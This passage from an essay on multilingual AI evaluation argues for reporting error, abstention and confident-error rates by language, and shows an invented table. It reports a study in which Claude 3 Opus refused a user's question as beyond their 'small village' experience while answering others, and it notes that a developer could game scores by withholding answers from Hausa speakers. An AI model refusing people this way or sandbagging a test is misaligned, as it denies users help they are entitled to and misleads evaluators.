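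Reporting results by group avoids this problem and shows when an average improves while some groups fall behind. Hu and colleagues found that better overall performance across languages did not necessarily come with greater fairness between them. But results by group don't give a single ranking of models. Three rates in each of 42 languages make 126 numbers, and anyone who has to pick one assistant will reduce them to one judgment somehow, perhaps by looking only at the English results.

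Publishing the results by group and letting each organisation apply its own weights is probably best. A charity that works only in Hausa would ignore the other 41 languages. A government with speakers of several languages could use the harm formula, publish its catch rates and severities, and show whether changing those values changes its choice. Choudhury and Deshpande suspect that researchers seldom use weighted averages because the weights are hard to determine and justify, which is a good reason to make the weights easy to replace.

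### Who chooses the weights

An outsider who sets $c$ at 0.1 for every speaker of a language assumes that all these speakers have nobody to ask and seldom notice mistakes. Many of them might find that insulting, some with good reason. The assumption can also do harm if the assistant makes it when answering users. In the experiment by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus told one invented user that a question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". It presented the refusal as a way to avoid misleading the user, though it could answer the same question for other people.

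Giving a group more weight in a test doesn't require an assistant to treat its members differently. If errors in Hausa count for more, the developer gains most by making the Hausa answers more accurate, which also helps a nurse in Kano who can check them. The risk is that a developer could also improve the score by withholding answers from Hausa speakers. Giving credit for the value of right answers reduces that incentive but doesn't remove it if the tester underestimates how much people want an answer.

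Declining to choose weights leaves them equal, which is also somebody's choice. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) distinguishes source users, whose content and judgements go into a test, from target users, whose needs its scores are supposed to reflect. The same distinction applies to weights. If developers in San Francisco estimate how bad a failed maize crop is, they are the source users and the farmers are the target users.

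Testers can narrow the gap by asking the farmers. A survey could ask whether they would accept advice on seed choice if it were right four times in five, whom they would consult first, and what they would do without an answer. HearsayBench suggests that testers can find local judges, at least on a modest scale. It recruited 57 people from 37 countries through international student communities, and they correctly recognised the situation behind 94.5% of 200 scenarios. But students with recent experience of a country may know little about its poorest farmers. The farmers will also disagree among themselves, so a tester should report the spread of their answers as well as the average.

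### What a report by group would contain

A useful report would give the rates of errors, abstentions and confident errors in each language. It would use the same stated confidence threshold throughout, and it would test the model that people actually use. Here are invented results for an assistant with instructions to answer only when it is at least 90% confident:

| Per 100 questions | English | Hausa | Kanuri |
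|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 88 | 68 | Not tested |
| Wrong | 6 | 14 | Not tested |
| Wrong and stated without a hedge | 4 | 11 | Not tested |
| Abstained | 5 | 15 | Not tested |
| Refused for other reasons | 1 | 3 | Not tested |

(The third row is part of the second.) The fixed threshold makes the languages comparable. If the assistant followed its instructions and judged its confidence correctly, no more than 10% of the answers it gave would be wrong. In English, 6 of 94 answers were wrong, or about 6%. In Hausa, 14 of 82 were wrong, or 17%, so the assistant is answering questions on which it should abstain. Without a common threshold, a developer could make the Hausa error rate look better by having the assistant abstain on most of the Hausa questions.

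Readers can combine the error rates with their own estimates of how many errors each group catches. If English speakers catch 80% of errors and Hausa speakers catch 10%, about 1 wrong answer per 100 questions goes unnoticed by English speakers and about 13 by Hausa speakers. Readers who distrust those estimates can still use the error rates alone.

The model under test should have the same settings, instructions and tools as the one on people's phones. If a company offers a cheaper model to people with slow connections, that model should have its own test results.

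The report should also state how many questions there were in each language, who wrote them and who marked the answers. The checklist in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* covers the intended users, the people who judged the answers and any assumptions about location. For a medical test, those assumptions would include which country's guidelines it follows.

Language is only a rough guide to who can check an answer, so separate results for high-stakes questions would also help. A tenant in Ohio with an eviction notice would learn more from the error rate on English questions about housing law than from the average for all English questions. The table should keep its empty Kanuri column so that a clinic in Maiduguri can see that it would have to run its own test before relying on the assistant.
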